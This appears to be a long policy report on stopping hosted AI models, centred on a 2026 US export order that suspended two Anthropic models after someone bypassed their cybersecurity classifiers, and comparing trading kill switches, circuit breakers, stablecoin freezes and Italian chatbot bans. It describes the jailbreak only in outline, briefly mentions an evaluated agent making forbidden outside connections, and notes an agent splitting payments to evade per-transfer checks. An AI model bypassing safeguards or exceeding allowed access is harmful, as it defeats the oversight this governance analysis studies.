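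Anthropic said it had deployed the model to hundreds of millions of people. If 100 million of them were foreign, and the company had built a nationality check over the weekend that caught 99% of them, a million would still have got through. Each might have counted as an unlicensed export. Few company lawyers would have accepted that risk, given the possible criminal penalties.

If a company's controls cannot single out what a rule forbids, the cautious response is to block the smallest group they can single out that includes everything forbidden. In June, that group was every user of the two models.

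Lutnick's letter of 26 June was easier to carry out because it distinguished customers by organisation, which Anthropic can do. It also exempted those organisations' foreign employees, so nobody had to check passports. Mythos 5 had a short list of customers, while Fable 5 was open to the public, which may partly explain why Mythos 5 returned first despite having fewer safeguards.

Export controls apply to foreigners, so officials who used them had little choice but to write an order about foreigners, even if an American criminal with the same model would be just as dangerous. The government may also have been content with the result. David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead official on AI, said the government had first asked Anthropic to repair the safeguards or withdraw the model.

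### Two accounts of the weakness

Both sides agree that someone got Fable 5 to do cybersecurity work that its classifiers were supposed to block, but they disagree about how much this mattered.

In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) summarizes the government's case as Sacks described it. By his account, a partner trusted by both Anthropic and the government demonstrated the bypass, the company refused to fix it or pull the model, and the government reluctantly used export controls as a last resort. Sacks said the weakness enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". In the letter, Lutnick cited the risk that military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia would use the models.

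Anthropic said on 12 June that it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass, which exposed a few minor, known software flaws. Over the next two weeks it tested other models for comparison, and several less capable ones found the same flaws, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. In one case Fable 5 had also written code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic reported that every model it tested could do this, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5.

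Anthropic's account is more specific, and outsiders with the Amazon report could check it. But the company chose the tests and stood to gain from getting its product back on the market. The government published no evaluation of its own. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, who heads Commerce's export control bureau, told a House hearing in July that such assessments come from another part of the department, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Yet Anthropic says CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If that is accurate, it is unclear which technical finding justified the order, unless another agency had one it kept secret.

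The government has a reasonable argument that doesn't depend on how bad the reported example was. Somebody got around the safeguards within days of release, and an official might wonder what a foreign intelligence service could do in a month. Anthropic itself expects people to eventually find universal jailbreaks, which unlock a wide range of forbidden abilities at once. The dispute is over whether a government should act on a sign that safeguards can fail or wait for evidence that the failure gives attackers something new. Anthropic argued that applying the first, lower standard to every developer would halt nearly all new frontier models. That seems right, since no developer knows how to make a model that resists every jailbreak attempt.

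The government did not apply that standard to everyone. Rozenshtein notes that it reportedly had no plans for similar controls on other models with comparable abilities. It had blacklisted Anthropic earlier in the year, after the company refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and some observers suspected the government was acting on a grudge. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reports that officials asked OpenAI, rather than ordering it, to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. Asking before release avoided cutting off customers who already relied on the model.

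### The terms on which access returned

Anthropic trained a new classifier to block the reported technique and says it does so in more than 99% of cases. The classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. When it blocks a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers the user instead.

The repair is slightly odd because Anthropic said that models including Opus 4.8 could find the same flaws. If its tests were sound, the new classifier blocked very little that an attacker could not get elsewhere. The repair would then matter mostly as evidence that Anthropic could close a gap quickly once someone reported it.

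The other terms concerned future conduct. In his letter of 30 June, Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for future releases, and report malicious activity, according to 9to5Mac. Anthropic separately promised designated officials early access to models that materially advance capabilities relevant to national security, along with staff to help test them. It also began drafting a scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The scale would score four things:

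- how much the jailbreak adds to what existing tools can do
- how many kinds of attack it helps with
- how much work it takes to turn it into an attack
- how easily other people could find it

If the government had accepted a scale like this beforehand, the two sides would have had something more useful to debate on 12 June than whether the weakness was "minor".

### Whether using a hosted model counts as an export

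The order took a fairly ordinary form, an is-informed letter, but applying one to every foreigner in the world was new. An is-informed letter is a private notice from Commerce telling one company that a named export now needs a licence. It takes effect without the public comment period that a new regulation normally requires. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive* explains that Commerce has regularly sent such letters to American sellers of chips and chipmaking equipment, usually about particular buyers in China.

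Lutnick relied on two provisions. One is section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations, which lets Commerce require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in certain countries. These include China, Russia and Venezuela, but not Canada or France, whose citizens the order also cut off. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities give some factual basis for the risk, but finds no precedent for basing a worldwide ban on it.

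The other provision, section 4817(b)(1) of title 50 of the US Code, comes from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. It contains no list of countries, so it fits a worldwide order better, but it may bring procedural duties. On 18 June four members of the House, two from each party, sent Lutnick twelve questions. They asked in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Rep. Liccardo's office, 2026) whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public notice process that they said the statute requires before the department identifies an emerging technology. Kessler later testified that no interagency review had taken place and that is-informed letters do not need one. His testimony addresses what the letter required, but less clearly what the statute requires.

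Even if both provisions apply, Commerce can only control exports, and it is unclear whether anyone exported anything. When a user in Paris sends Fable 5 a question, the weights stay on the server and only the answer goes to France. For foreigners inside the United States, the government must rely on the deemed export rule, which treats releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person on American soil as an export to that person's home country. Showing a controlled design to a German engineer in Ohio, for example, counts as exporting it to Germany.

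The legal outcome then depends on whether a reply from a hosted model "releases" the model. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that it probably does not, because the user never sees the weights, the design or the source code. In a 2016 rule, Commerce explained that theoretical or potential access to technology is not a release, because such access reveals nothing. Three of its advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, treat remote use of cloud software as outside the controls, and Mayer Brown notes that they were still on the department's website in June.

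The government's best reply is probably to point to distillation, in which someone sends a model a huge number of questions and trains another model on the answers. Anthropic has itself complained that Chinese laboratories do this. If enough answers let a competitor reproduce much of what the model can do, then each answer arguably releases a little of the technology. Harvard Law Review responds by comparing distillation to reverse engineering ordinary software. With enough work, a skilled person can recover something like the source code from a finished program, yet the regulations expressly exclude finished programs from the deemed export rule. Treating the similarly laborious copying of a model more strictly would be strange, though a court might think that distillation works well enough to justify the difference.

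Rozenshtein suggests an argument that avoids the question of release. The regulations define technology to include information necessary to develop or use a controlled item. An answer that helps someone build a controlled hacking tool might therefore be technology itself, and the user certainly receives it. But this argument would support a ban only on particular answers. Lutnick restricted the models as a whole, which also covers answers that contain nothing on a control list, such as a cake recipe.

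The government's case is strongest for the weights. An employee who can copy them has the technology in every sense, so the deemed export rule plausibly applies if that employee is foreign. On the narrowest reading, therefore, Commerce could have barred some of Anthropic's researchers, who might have been needed to repair the safeguards, but none of its customers.

Congress seems to have doubted that existing law covers remote use. In January the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give Commerce power over foreigners' remote access to controlled technology. The bill was still pending when Lutnick sent his letter. Opponents of the order can fairly ask why the bill is needed if Commerce already had that power.

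One customer, the Californian legal software company Legion LegalTech, sued the government in Washington on 23 June because the shutdown had cut off its developers in Canada. It asked the judge to set the order aside and called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential", according to CNA's *Legal tech firm sues US over order limiting foreign access*. Anthropic was not a party to the suit. It was negotiating with officials almost daily and had more to gain from a quick settlement than from a judgment months later. Legion dropped the case after the government withdrew the order, Sawicki (2026) reported on 7 July in *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted*.

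No court ruled on any of these arguments, and Commerce could try the same thing again. Kessler told the House committee that AI companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they avoid the voluntary testing set up by an executive order in June. Anthropic warned investors in its share prospectus that similar actions could recur, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). Even a doubtful legal power can stop a hosted model if the company complies first and the dispute ends before a judge rules.

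### A shutdown procedure for hosted models

Suppose Marlowe, the invented developer, receives a lawful order to stop the hosted version of Heron. Its engineers first need a list of every route to the model, preferably one made before the order comes.

Fable 5 shows how long such a list can get in three days. Anthropic offered the model through its chat application, its coding tools and an interface for other programs. AWS (2026) sold access in two ways, and Google Cloud and Microsoft also offered the model. GitHub (2026) added it to its Copilot programming assistant, where customers could select it in ten places, including code editors and a phone app. Notion's customers could build their own agents on it. Anthropic's employees also had access.

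For each route, Marlowe should record who runs the machines that hold the weights. A cloud partner that runs Heron on its own servers has to act, which is why Anthropic had to ask AWS to revoke access, but a company that only forwards requests does not. Netlify, a web-hosting company, ran a gateway that forwarded requests to Fable 5. Pingoru's *Netlify incident* (2026) shows that by 4:25 the next morning Netlify was reporting that those requests were failing. Marlowe's contracts should oblige each partner that runs Heron on its own servers to cut off access on request, at any hour, because the order may bind only Marlowe.

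Customers' automated programs need separate handling because they may keep retrying a model that has been shut off all weekend, or stop halfway through a task. Switching them to a substitute model keeps work going. Pingoru's *Notion incident* (2026) records that Notion switched its customers' agents to Opus 4.8. But an agent that behaved well on one model may behave differently on another, so customers should be told about the switch and be able to refuse it.

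Marlowe then has to decide how much to block, and this depends on what its controls can tell apart.

| What to block | What the company must be able to tell apart | How Anthropic used it in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Particular users | One customer from another | Restored Mythos 5 to listed organisations after 26 June |
| A capability | Forbidden requests from permitted ones | Trained a new classifier before Fable 5 returned |
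| The whole model | One model from another | Shut down both models on 12 June |

Blocking the whole model is the crudest option but also the fastest. A new classifier takes time to train and test, and it will block some harmless requests and allow some harmful ones. If Heron is dangerous enough to justify an emergency order, Marlowe should usually shut it down first and add narrower controls as they become ready. Anthropic's case roughly followed this sequence, though more through negotiation than by plan. The main exception to shutting down first is a model that critical services depend on.

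Before anyone deletes anything, Marlowe must preserve the weights, the safeguard settings, the access records and, if possible, the conversations that caused the alarm. Companies often delete conversations on a schedule. Anthropic kept Fable 5's prompts and outputs for up to 30 days, so conversations from the launch on 9 June would have been gone by about 9 July. The controls ended before that, but a longer investigation would have lost its earliest evidence unless someone had suspended the deletions. For the other Claude models in Copilot, GitHub describes an arrangement under which Anthropic retains no data, so an order to preserve those conversations would come too late.

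To confirm the stop, Marlowe's engineers should send a test request through every route on the list, from several regions. They should also check that sessions and agents already running have stopped and that the weights are no longer loaded on any chip that serves customers. Public status pages are a poor substitute for these checks. Netlify marked its Fable 5 incident as resolved on 15 June, more than two weeks before the model came back. Almost all the published evidence that Anthropic's shutdown worked comes from Anthropic and the companies that resold its model. That is acceptable when everyone wants to comply, but an authority that trusted Marlowe less would send its own inspectors.

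At the start of Heron's shutdown, someone should write down what Marlowe must show before the model can return, and who decides. The House members asked Lutnick for these criteria six days into Anthropic's shutdown. Without them, Anthropic could not know whether a better classifier would be enough, and its customers could not tell whether to wait or rebuild their products on another model. Once Marlowe has permission, it can restore access for a few known customers, test the new safeguards with them, and then reopen the other routes one at a time.

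### Why it took only one evening

Anthropic publicly called the order a misunderstanding but obeyed it. Its compliance mattered more than any other factor, because a company that refused could have kept its model running during a long argument about whether a model's reply counts as an export.

The order was also easier to enforce because the weights were held by Anthropic and a few large cloud companies, all of them American and with other business to protect. A foreign partner with servers abroad might have ignored the order, and a letter to Anthropic could not affect Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model. If Anthropic's tests were right, people who wanted to find the flaws in the Amazon report could have used Kimi K2.7 throughout the 18 days of controls.

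Commerce saved time by issuing the letter without a review by other departments, a public notice or a hearing. A fairer procedure would probably have taken longer, although an authority can act first and hold the hearing soon afterwards.

Finally, Fable 5 was only three days old, so most customers could go back to what they had used before its release, and Anthropic's older models were still running. But some users were harmed. Legion said its developers had lost their main tool overnight, and more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter asking the government to lift the restrictions. According to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook*, allied governments also lost access, and many had been relying on Mythos to find weaknesses in critical systems. After a year of use, far more customers would have built their work around the model,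 and some would have let their older systems lapse. The same order could then have shut down services whose owners had no replacement ready and might not have known they depended on the model.

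## Building the stop in advance: what financial markets require

On the evening of 12 June, Anthropic had to carry out the government's order with the controls it already had, none of which could check a user's nationality. In the US and the EU, by contrast, financial firms that send orders to an exchange by computer must install blocks before they trade and review them every year. The record of these operator controls gives some idea of what would happen if governments made AI companies build a stop in advance.

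### Checks before an order reaches the exchange

Orders reach a stock exchange through its members and subscribers, which are mostly brokers. Some brokers let customers send orders directly through the broker's connection and under its identifier, so a fault in a customer's software can flood the market with orders in the broker's name. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) responded with Rule 15c3-5, the Market Access Rule. *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access* (2010), the SEC release that adopted the rule, applies it both to brokers that give customers this access and to brokers that trade for themselves.

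The rule, *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (2011), requires a broker to reject any order that would take the customer, or the broker itself, over a credit or capital limit that the broker set beforehand. The broker must also reject orders with an unreasonable price or size, orders that look like duplicates, and orders from people who are not allowed to trade the security. If a customer with a $10 million limit has already used $9.8 million, an order for $300,000 would bring the total to $10.1 million. The broker's system has to refuse it even if the customer is rich, and nobody needs to judge whether the order is wise.

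These controls must stay under the broker's "direct and exclusive control", so a customer can't loosen them. A broker may delegate some of the regulatory checks to a customer that is a registered broker and knows the end customer better, but it remains responsible for the result. Every year the broker must review whether the controls work, and its chief executive must certify that they comply.

The rule requires "appropriate" thresholds and "reasonably designed" controls, and lets each broker set the numbers. This flexibility makes sense because the same rule has to cover both small and very large firms, but it also means that a broker can sincerely believe it complies while its controls have a large gap.

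### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

Knight Capital accounted for about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. The Market Access Rule had applied to it since July 2011, with some parts delayed until that November. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes what happened on 1 August 2012. Knight settled the order without admitting or denying its findings.

Knight's automated router, SMARS, split customers' orders into smaller ones for different trading venues. In late July, Knight installed new code on the router for a New York Stock Exchange programme that would start on 1 August. The new code reused a flag, a yes-or-no setting that had once switched on a function called Power Peg. Knight had stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but had left it on the servers. In 2005, Knight had moved the counter that signalled to Power Peg when an order was complete,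 and it had not tested the function since.

A technician copied the new code to seven of the eight SMARS servers and missed the last one. Nobody checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a second person to do so.

At about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, an internal system began sending emails that named SMARS and gave the error "Power Peg disabled". It sent 97 before the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. When trading began, seven servers worked correctly, but on the eighth the flag switched on Power Peg. Power Peg no longer had its counter, so it kept sending new orders for purchases and sales that were already complete.

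Knight's engineers looked for the fault while the router was still connected to the market. In one attempted fix, they removed the new code from the seven healthy servers, which then started malfunctioning like the eighth. Knight took about 45 minutes to stop the orders. By then, the router had turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight held about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares, had sold short another $3.15 billion, and lost over $460 million.

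An automatic limit would probably have stopped this almost at once. The unwanted trades collected in an internal account with a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected that limit to anything that could block an order. If the positions had grown at a steady rate, they would have passed $2 million in under a second. Senior staff saw a large position building when the market opened, but their monitoring screen didn't display the limits or raise alarms, and it lagged when trading was heavy. The account also mixed trades from several sources, so they couldn't quickly tell where the position came from.

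### Why the legal duty did not produce a working stop

Knight had a strong financial reason to build a stop that worked, so weak penalties are a poor explanation for its failure to do so. By the time the SEC (2013) fined it $12 million, in the agency's first enforcement action under the rule, Knight had already lost about 38 times that amount in the accident.

The order points instead to how Knight checked its own compliance. Knight's staff mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that each worked as intended. They did not ask what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned. Most of Knight's checks took place before orders reached the router, and nothing compared the orders leaving it with those that had gone in. A list of existing controls would not reveal that this comparison was missing.

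Knight had also had a warning in October 2011, when one of its trading desks accidentally used leftover test data to quote live prices, which cost the firm nearly $7.5 million. Knight repaired that system and added an item to a checklist, but did not consider whether its other systems could send bad orders too.

In March 2012 Knight's chief executive signed a statement that the firm had "processes" to comply with the rule, but the rule requires certification that the controls themselves comply. The SEC accepted that this was a drafting error and that he believed he was certifying the right thing. Even a correctly worded certificate would have been false, because the controls on SMARS did not comply. As part of the settlement, Knight had to hire an independent consultant to examine its software releases, limits and incident procedures, a review that would have been much more useful two years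 earlier.

### The European duty to cancel everything at once

The EU's rules date from four years after the accident and are far more specific. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) covers investment firms that trade by algorithm. Article 12 requires a "kill functionality", the ability to immediately cancel any or all of the firm's unexecuted orders at every venue. The firm must also know which algorithm, and which trader, desk or client, is responsible for each order, because otherwise it could only cancel all orders or none.

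*Kill functionality* (2017), from the EU's markets regulator, ESMA, allows firms to combine switches with written procedures, as long as one decision is enough to immediately withdraw all their orders or any subset of them. Firms had asked whether they needed a single button connected to every system they owned, and ESMA answered that they did not.

A kill function alone would have done little for Knight. It cancels orders that are still waiting, and Knight's orders were turning into completed trades by the million. The neighbouring articles would have helped more:

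- Article 11 requires a designated person to review any material change to the live trading systems before the firm makes it.
- Article 15 requires a throttle that counts how many times a strategy has repeated itself. At a preset number the system switches off, and it stays off until a designated member of staff turns it back on.
- Article 16 requires alerts within five seconds of an event. Both the trader in charge and somebody independent of that trader must monitor the trading, and the authorities must be able to reach the monitoring staff at all times.

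The regulation also requires the firm to test its systems and controls once a year at twice the highest volume of messages and trades of the previous six months. The firm must also test its arrangements for shutting down an algorithm every year, and it must be able to shut one down without causing disorder in the market. It must test its emergency contacts too, including those for outside trading hours.

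The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* (2017) requires trading venues to have a second switch, which can cancel a member's orders if the member is technically unable to do so, or after the venue or the authority has suspended trading. Stopping the orders therefore doesn't depend entirely on the firm whose software has failed.

Detailed rules have not produced uniform supervision. ESMA (2026) published a briefing for national authorities in February because their practices had diverged, including on pre-trade controls, testing and outsourced trading systems. According to the law firm CMS's *ESMA Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU*, the briefing is not binding, but firms should treat it as a clear statement of what supervisors expect.

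### Halting the whole market

The controls described so far stop one firm. US exchanges can also halt trading for everyone, using circuit breakers they introduced after the Dow Jones index fell 22.6% in one day in October 1987. Today's version compares the S&P 500 index with the previous day's close. A fall of 7% or 13% pauses all share trading for 15 minutes, unless it happens at 3:25 pm or later. A fall of 20% ends trading for the day. A computer checks the index every second and sends the halt message, so no official has to decide whether to halt trading.

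Before 2020 the breakers had operated on only one day, in October 1997. In March 2020, as the pandemic spread, the 7% breaker operated four times in ten days, including one second after the market opened on 16 March. The exchanges and their industry advisers reviewed these events in the *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021) and found that all of the more than 9,000 listed securities had halted on time. But the futures exchange CME did not receive the automatic messages, so its staff waited for the announcement on a conference call and then halted trading by hand, about a minute late. Some 4,400 contracts traded in the meantime.

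It is less clear whether a halt calms the market. A halt gives people time to think, but the prospect of one may make them sell sooner to avoid being stuck with falling shares during the pause. Economists call this the magnet effect.

The working group concluded that the halts of March 2020 had calmed the market and that there was no evidence of a magnet effect. A study by the World Federation of Exchanges, the industry's trade body, found that selling pressure eased after the halts and that traders tended to hold back just before them. Both findings come from the people who run the halts, and the working group's evidence is weaker than its conclusion suggests. The index fell by 6% on five days that month and reached the 7% threshold on four of them. Five days are too few to tell whether the threshold was pulling prices down. The group also concluded that volatility settled at about the levels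 of January 2020, but in its detailed analysis this was true mainly of exchange-traded funds and similar products. Volatility more generally settled at the level of the turbulent weeks around the halts.

Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, built a mathematical model of a market with and without a breaker. With a breaker, volatility rises sharply as the market nears the threshold, which makes a halt more likely. They found the same pattern in S&P 500 futures trading from 2013 to 2020, but markets are usually more volatile during large falls anyway, so it is difficult to know how much the threshold added. Chen told Vereckey, in *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers*, that he saw no obvious signs of market dysfunction in March 2020 and that trading would probably have been fine without the halts. In the model, however, breakers can leave investors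 better or worse off, depending on how much of the trading is irrational speculation.

There is less dispute about thresholds that are too tight. China introduced a breaker with a 5% threshold in January 2016 and quickly abolished it after it halted the market on two of its first four days. Wang, Kim and colleagues found that the halts failed to stabilise prices (*Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China*).

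The Americans took a long time to settle on their trigger levels. The original triggers, set in 1988, were fixed numbers of index points, equivalent at the time to falls of 12% and 19%. As share prices rose, those points came to represent smaller percentage falls. By October 1997 a fall of 4.54% was enough to halt the market, which SEC staff thought was far too little. The exchanges moved to 10%, 20% and 30%. In the "flash crash" of May 2010, the Dow fell about 9% within minutes without reaching the lowest trigger, and the exchanges changed the levels again.

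### Frozen dollars and a program without an owner

All these controls assume that somebody still runs the system. Two kinds of cryptocurrency software show how much depends on this.

A stablecoin is a digital token that its issuer promises to exchange for a fixed amount of money, usually a dollar. Users transfer the tokens on a blockchain, a shared public ledger, but the issuer can keep the power to freeze them. The GENIUS Act of 2025 (the U.S. Congress' *119th Congress Public Law 27*) uses the term "lawful order" to cover orders that require an issuer to seize, freeze or "burn" (destroy) its stablecoins, or to prevent their transfer.

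In April 2026 the Treasury's anti-money-laundering and sanctions offices, FinCEN and OFAC, proposed detailed requirements for stablecoin issuers in *Permitted Payment Stablecoin Issuer Anti-Money Laundering/Countering the Financing of Terrorism Program* (2026). Issuers would need the technical ability to carry out lawful orders as well as a policy of obeying them. According to Morrison Foerster's *Treasury Proposes New AML/CFT and Sanctions Obligations for Payment Stablecoin Issuers*, this requirement would extend to the secondary market, where holders pay one another without involving the issuer. Business Law Today's *From Money Transmitters to PPSIs* gives January 2027 as the planned start date. A further Treasury proposal, published in the Federal Register in August 2026, would also require foreign issuers to be able to comply with lawful orders.

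WilmerHale's *Treasury Announces Proposed Rule to Implement the GENIUS Act’s Requirements* (2026) explains that an issuer would have to freeze only coins or wallets that can be identified with "reasonable particularity". An AI law with the same condition would push officials to name an account, an organisation or a model version, which a host can find in its records. "All foreign nationals" would not meet this condition, so such a rule would have been useful to Anthropic in June.

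Tornado Cash is the opposite case. It is a mixer, a service that pools cryptocurrency from many users so that outsiders can't tell whose money came out. It runs on smart contracts, which are programs that run automatically on a blockchain, and its sponsors had permanently changed the ones that do the mixing so that no one could alter them again. The US sanctions office, OFAC, still put Tornado Cash on its sanctions list. Morgan Lewis' *Fifth Circuit Rejects OFAC’s Tornado Cash Sanctions* (2024) explains that this barred Americans from any dealings with it, and that the listing included its website and a number of wallet addresses.

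Six users sued, arguing that the unchangeable contracts were not "property", which is what the sanctions statute lets the government block. A district court ruled against them, but *Fifth Circuit Holds that OFAC May Not Maintain Sanctions*, by Levin, McDonald and colleagues, reports that the appeal court agreed with the users on 26 November 2024. The judges reasoned that nobody could control the contracts or exclude others from using them. BCLP's *Fifth Circuit Rules OFAC Cannot Sanction Tornado Cash* notes that the ruling may not help the many decentralised services whose organisers have kept some control.

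The case depended on one word in a statute, which Congress could change. That would make it illegal again for Americans to use the contracts, and many people would obey, but the contracts would keep running. With a stablecoin, the government can send its order to a company that can carry it out. A duty to build a stop therefore has to bind the developer while it still has control, and may have to forbid it from giving up that control, as an AI developer does when it publishes a model's weights.

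### What carries over to AI

A trader refused by one broker can try another, but every broker with access to the exchange has the same duty to check. AI requests don't all have to pass through such a check. Marlowe and its cloud partner can each check every request to Heron on their own servers, but a customer they refuse can use another company's model or a downloaded one. A duty on AI hosts would resemble the Market Access Rule only if it covered every host of a comparably capable model, and even then it would miss people who run models on their own machines.

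Harm is also much harder to measure than money. The broker in the earlier example only had to compare $10.1 million with $10 million. A request for Heron to look for flaws in a power company's software may be identical whether it comes from the company's security team or an attacker. Classifiers can estimate which is more likely, but they make mistakes in both directions, as Anthropic's did with ordinary programming requests.

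A host can, however, track how many agents a customer is running, how long they have gone without human attention, how much they have spent, how many outside computers they have contacted and how often their logins have failed. Limits on these quantities would do little to prevent a single dangerous answer to a clever question. They would be much better at catching an agent that is out of control, or a stolen account that suddenly does a hundred times its normal work.

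Such a limit might have mattered before the Hugging Face breach, when OpenAI's staff let the evaluation continue despite early warnings. A throttle like the one in Article 15 would have stopped the test at the first forbidden connection, and a named person would have had to restart it. That person might have made the same mistake, but continuing would have required a decision attributable to them, whereas in June the test kept running as long as nobody intervened.

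AI companies have weaker incentives to prevent harm than trading firms do. The losses from Knight's faulty router fell mainly on Knight, but if one of Marlowe's customers used Heron to black out a city, most of the harm would fall on the city. Self-assessment failed at Knight even though the firm was risking its own capital, so relying on it at a firm that mostly risks other people's safety would be optimistic.

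The market-wide breaker looks like the hardest part to copy. The S&P 500 is a single number that a computer updates every second, and nobody has a comparable index of the harm AI is doing. A pause in share trading also lasts only 15 minutes, unless the fall reaches 20%, while a suspended AI model may be gone for weeks. There could even be a magnet effect, in which customers who expected Heron to disappear on Friday might spend Thursday collecting as many of its answers as possible to train a replacement. That is a reason to keep the time between announcing a stop and carrying it out very short.

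### What an equivalent duty would demand

The shutdown capabilities in the AI Kill Switch Act roughly correspond to the EU's kill function. Knight's experience suggests that the duties around the switch matter at least as much as the switch itself. For Marlowe, those duties might look like this.

| | What Marlowe would have to do | How an inspector could check |
|---|---|---|
| Limits | Before each release, set maximums for agents, running time, spending and outside connections, and disable whatever exceeds them | Exceed each limit from a test account |
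| Named staff | Give one person the job of approving changes, and give somebody outside the product team the power to stop Heron | Telephone both of them at three o'clock on a Sunday morning |
| Drills | Shut Heron down on every route at least once a year, including under twice its normal peak load | Choose the date without warning and time the result |
| Logs | Record who made and approved each change, and connect every request to an account and a model version | Pick a request at random and ask Marlowe to trace it |

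Marlowe should base its limits on records of normal use. If its busiest honest customer runs 200 agents at once, a limit of 210 will soon interrupt legitimate work. After enough false alarms, the staff will restore service without checking what happened. A limit of 5,000 would avoid this but might never be triggered. Marlowe will probably get the number wrong at first, as the stock exchanges did, so the law should let it adjust the limit quickly but require it to record the reason.

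The EU tells trading firms to run their stress tests without affecting live trading, and a hospital that uses Heron would want the same protection. But a shutdown drill on a copy of the system won't reveal a live server that somebody forgot to update. Marlowe could rehearse the full shutdown on a copy, then cut off a small part of the live service at a time its customers know about, to check whether the real machines behave like the copy.

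The cloud partner should hold a second switch, as exchanges do, in case Marlowe's own controls fail or its staff can't be reached. The chief executive's annual certificate would be more useful if it had to include test results, because it would then be difficult to sign unless someone had run the test. These results could include how many minutes passed between the decision to stop and Heron's last answer, and which routes stayed open too long.

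### Rules that a machine checks before an AI acts

Some engineers want to go further and write legal limits in a form that a computer can check each time an AI system tries to act. *Technical Enforcement of the EU AI Act and Global AI Laws* (Das, 2026) describes one such design, intended for systems where a mistake could be irreversible, such as weapons, power grids and satellites.

Suppose an AI agent tries to pay a supplier €8,500. In Das's design, the agent can prepare the payment but can't make it. It submits a precise description, including the amount and the recipient, to a protected component outside the model. That component checks the description against the current rules, which might require a person to approve any transfer above €10,000. If the payment passes, the component issues a permission containing a digital fingerprint of the description. Just before the money moves, a second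 check recalculates the fingerprint and confirms that the permission is still valid and unused. If the agent has since changed the recipient, the fingerprints don't match and the payment fails. It also fails if the rules are out of date or the permission is missing.

This resembles the Market Access Rule, and it suits actions with clear descriptions, such as payments or commands to open a valve. It would not help much with a written answer that teaches somebody to attack a power station, because the harm comes later and somewhere else. An agent could also move €17,000 in two payments of €8,500, and both would pass a check applied to each transfer separately. Brokers have to apply their limits to a customer's combined orders for much the same reason, and a careful author would write the payment rule the same way.

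The proposal has no official standing. It is an Internet-Draft, a working document that anyone may submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops the internet's technical standards. Das wrote it alone, as an independent inventor, and labelled it informational. It will expire on 9 March 2027 unless a new version replaces it. Das does not claim that a company using the design would comply with the EU's AI Act, and leaves lawyers and regulators to decide what the law requires before anyone translates those requirements into code.

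The design also works only if the agent has no other way to act. Before Marlowe could rely on it for Heron, its engineers would have to find every password, tool and network connection an agent could use to bypass the check.

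## Stopping a system whose operator is abroad or whose weights are public

A broker's limits and a host's kill function work only if the owner obeys the country that requires them. Suppose a foreign company with no office in the country that banned Heron downloads Heron Mini and offers it to the public as a chat service. The company can ignore the regulator's order, and the regulator then has to turn to others the service depends on, such as the app stores that list it, the banks that handle its money, the cloud companies that rent it machines, the networks that carry its traffic and the businesses that use it.

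### An order to a company with European plans

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, has tried to stop two foreign chatbots. On 30 March 2023 it ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy until further notice. It relied on the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, which lets national authorities limit or ban such processing under Article 58(2)(f). A chatbot can't answer people without processing what they type, so the order effectively banned ChatGPT in Italy.

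The order took effect when OpenAI received it. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory, OpenAI itself had blocked users in Italy by 1 April. The Garante offered to suspend the order if OpenAI made a set of changes by the end of April (Garante Privacy's *ChatGPT* gives the terms), and OpenAI reopened the service on 28 April.

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, fined OpenAI €15 million in November 2024, but the Court of Rome annulled the decision in March 2026 without considering whether OpenAI had broken the law. The law firm ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026) explains that OpenAI had set up an Irish subsidiary in March 2023, which Ireland's regulator formally recognised in February 2024. Under the GDPR, a company with a main office in the EU answers mostly to the authority where that office is, so the Garante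 should have handed the case to Ireland's regulator.

A local office gives European regulators someone to hold responsible, but it can also take the case away from the country that wants to act. National authorities can still take urgent provisional measures, and that power matters more for stopping a deployment than the power to fine.

### An order to a company with no office in Europe

The second chatbot came from the Chinese company DeepSeek. After a complaint from the consumer group Altroconsumo, the Garante sent DeepSeek questions on 28 January 2025 and gave it 20 days to reply, according to D'Ottavio's *The Garante imposes a definitive limitation on the processing*. The app disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian stores on 29 January. The Garante's president told ANSA (2025) he didn't know if this "was down to us or not".

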